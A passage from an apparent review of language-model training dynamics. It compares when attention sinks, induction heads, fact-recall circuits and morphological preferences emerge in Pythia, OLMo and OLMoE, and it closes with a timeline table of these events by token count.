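None of the three models had sinks in its first two layers at any checkpoint. The sinks appeared first in the middle layers, then spread to earlier and later layers. In OLMoE, they did not reach the third layer until about halfway through training. Xu suggests that a sink may be useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several tokens, but did not test this.

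### Circuits that change their members

A model can keep an ability while the heads that provide it change. Xu compared the first set of induction heads in each model with the final set. Of the distinct heads across the two sets, 33% appeared in both for Pythia and OLMo, and 29% for OLMoE.

These overlaps are similar, but the heads changed in different ways. OLMo kept its one early induction head and added two more, which gives an overlap of one third. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads at first gave the right token 165 and 156 times as much attention as it would get if attention were spread evenly, but by the end these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. Sinks were much more stable. In all three models, every head that became a sink remained one, and the number of sinks in OLMoE grew from 4 to 176.

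Xu switched off the former induction heads to test whether they still mattered. In Pythia, this lowered accuracy on the copying task by 10.2 percentage points early in training but did no harm at the end, when the heads had become sinks. One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead begun to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which may be a first step in finding the token that followed that copy. Switching this head off at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of the 4–5% or so that remained.

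A head can therefore stop looking like an induction head and still help with copying, so the overlap in attention patterns makes the working circuit seem to have changed more than it did. Only OLMoE had heads that took on this second role, and Xu had only one training run per model, so different heads might well change in another run.

The components involved in fact recall change in a similar way. *Time Course MechInterp* traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to OLMo 7B's predictions on 160 facts, using checkpoints up to 838 billion tokens and the final model. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed to many kinds of token were fairly stable, while those that contributed only to the answers to particular facts changed the most. Feed-forward layers changed less than heads.

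At the last checkpoint before the final model, the overlap in answer-specific heads was only 0.2. More than two thirds of the final model's 2,731 billion training tokens came after that checkpoint, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the heads changed rapidly at the end of training. Some of the turnover may also come from the method, which counts a head as active if its score is above 0.1, so heads near that threshold can switch category without changing much.

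The model could answer questions about places earlier than questions about people. Its accuracy first reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for locations and 293 billion for names. The researchers think names took longer because the training data contain many more well-known people than well-known places, which leaves more names to choose between. So even for one kind of ability, the measured timing depends on which facts a test includes.

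### Do particular skills have three phases?

Two studies from late 2026 also describe three phases, each for a particular skill. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines morphology, the way words change form to show things such as number and tense. For example, after "I love", a model should assign a higher probability to "books." than to "book." The full stop is needed because "book" alone could begin a longer phrase, such as "book clubs".

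In Pythia, the preference for correct forms was steady until a turning point before 100 million tokens. It then grew until somewhere between 1 and 10 billion tokens and levelled off. By the end of training, the models assigned correct forms roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of incorrect ones. OLMo 3 seemed to follow the same course, but it has no public checkpoints near the first turning point.

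These three phases are the flat start, the rise and the flat end of a single learning curve. Almost any skill a model learns would have them, so they don't independently support the three phases that Michaelov and colleagues or Li and colleagues describe. Michaelov and colleagues' phases are behavioural, with one strategy giving way to another, while Li and colleagues' are geometric, with a quantity that falls, rises and falls again.

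Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also tracked how closely the vectors for their test words resembled those in the final model. In Pythia, the similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They conclude that models learn morphology before meaning. The timings are useful, but similarity to the final vectors is a doubtful measure of meaning. It could change if all the vectors rotated together, even though the words would still relate to each other in the same way, and it must reach its maximum by the end of training in any model.

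The entity comparison study by Chan and colleagues is a stronger test because it changes the training data to see whether the phases change too. Besides measuring OLMo-2, they trained 163-million-parameter models on 1.1 billion tokens of natural text mixed with correct comparisons of countries by area. As with OLMo-2, they predicted the models' choices from frequency, position and true size, then removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the prediction became.

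| Share of comparison sentences | Phases |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position; the model never learns the task |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then correct answers from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then correct answers within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was nearly the same in every mixture, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The phase became much weaker when Chan and colleagues made all countries about equally common in the natural text. It almost disappeared when they did the same in the comparison sentences, and the model then learned the task fastest. So the frequency phase depends on uneven data, and the position phase is not a necessary step towards the right answer.

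Uneven data had the opposite effect in the biography experiment, where moderate unevenness shortened the plateau. The results probably differ because frequency is a useful shortcut in the comparison task. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so a model that picks the more common name is often right. The biography task has no such shortcut, and people who appear often give the model more practice at attending to names.

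The small experiment is partly artificial because the comparison sentences used the same wording as the test. Other work on artificial data supports the broader idea that models learn simple statistics first. Parley (2026) used a made-up grammar in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* and found that transformers relied on the last few tokens before they learned to use the structure of whole sentences.

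### The Pythia events on one axis

Many of these studies use Pythia, so their findings can go on a single training timeline. One Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens. The table also includes some results from earlier sections.

| Tokens | Steps | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | First few | Hidden states become nearly parallel | Gopalani and Hu |
| By 0.1 billion | By 48 | Preference for correct word forms starts to grow | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
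| 0.07–0.13 billion | 32–64 | Simple word statistics start to explain at least half of the variation in predictions, except in the two smallest models | Michaelov and colleagues |
| 0.8 billion | 390 | Induction heads begin to form, according to the formula based on batch and context size | *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* |
| 1.1–2.1 billion | 512–1,000 | A head in Pythia 1B first passes the induction threshold | Xu |
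| About 2 billion | About 1,000 | Few-shot accuracy starts to rise | Yin and Steinhardt |
| About 2 billion | About 1,000 | Fit to human reading times peaks | Research discussed by Aoyama and Wilcox |
| 1–10 billion | 480–4,800 | Preference for correct word forms levels off | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| 1.1–6.3 billion | 512–3,000 | Attention sinks reach 10% of heads in Pythia 1B | Xu |
| About 34 billion | About 16,000 | Function vector heads appear | Yin and Steinhardt |
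| 80–300 billion | 38,000–143,000 | Attention sinks reach half of heads in Pythia 1B | Xu |
| After 100 billion | After 48,000 | Word vectors settle near their final directions | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |

In Xu's main results, Pythia's induction heads appear at 6 billion tokens, but in a separate check in the same preprint, one head already had a ratio of 125 at step 1,000. The table uses the earlier date, step 1,000. It omits the later behavioural boundaries, which come at different steps in different Pythia models, and the geometric boundaries, which Li and colleagues present mainly as graphs.

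The first changes in word forms and in simple statistics both appear at around 0.1 billion tokens, and they may partly be the same event. A model learning which words are common will change the probabilities of "book" and "books" whether or not it has learned anything about plurals.

A second group of changes falls between about 1 and 6 billion tokens. Induction heads form, few-shot accuracy starts to rise, the fit to human reading times peaks, and the first attention sinks appear. These changes could all be part of one broad reorganisation of attention, but their dates are too imprecise to show it. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of 1 billion tokens, so any change in that gap first shows up at step 1,000. The dates also come from models of different sizes.

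The later changes are clearly separate. Function vector heads appear roughly 30 billion tokens after the first induction heads, and sinks and word vectors continue to change long after that. By then, the preference for correct word forms has been stable for tens of billions of tokens.

Studies of OLMo would miss most of this sequence because their checkpoints start too late. Xu's first OLMo 1B checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens, and the first checkpoints for OLMoE and in the fact-recall study of OLMo 7B come after 20 billion. If these models developed at about the same token counts as Pythia, only the last three events in the table would happen after 20 billion tokens. A study that starts there can track changes in which components belong to a circuit, but it is unlikely to capture the plateau before the circuits first formed.
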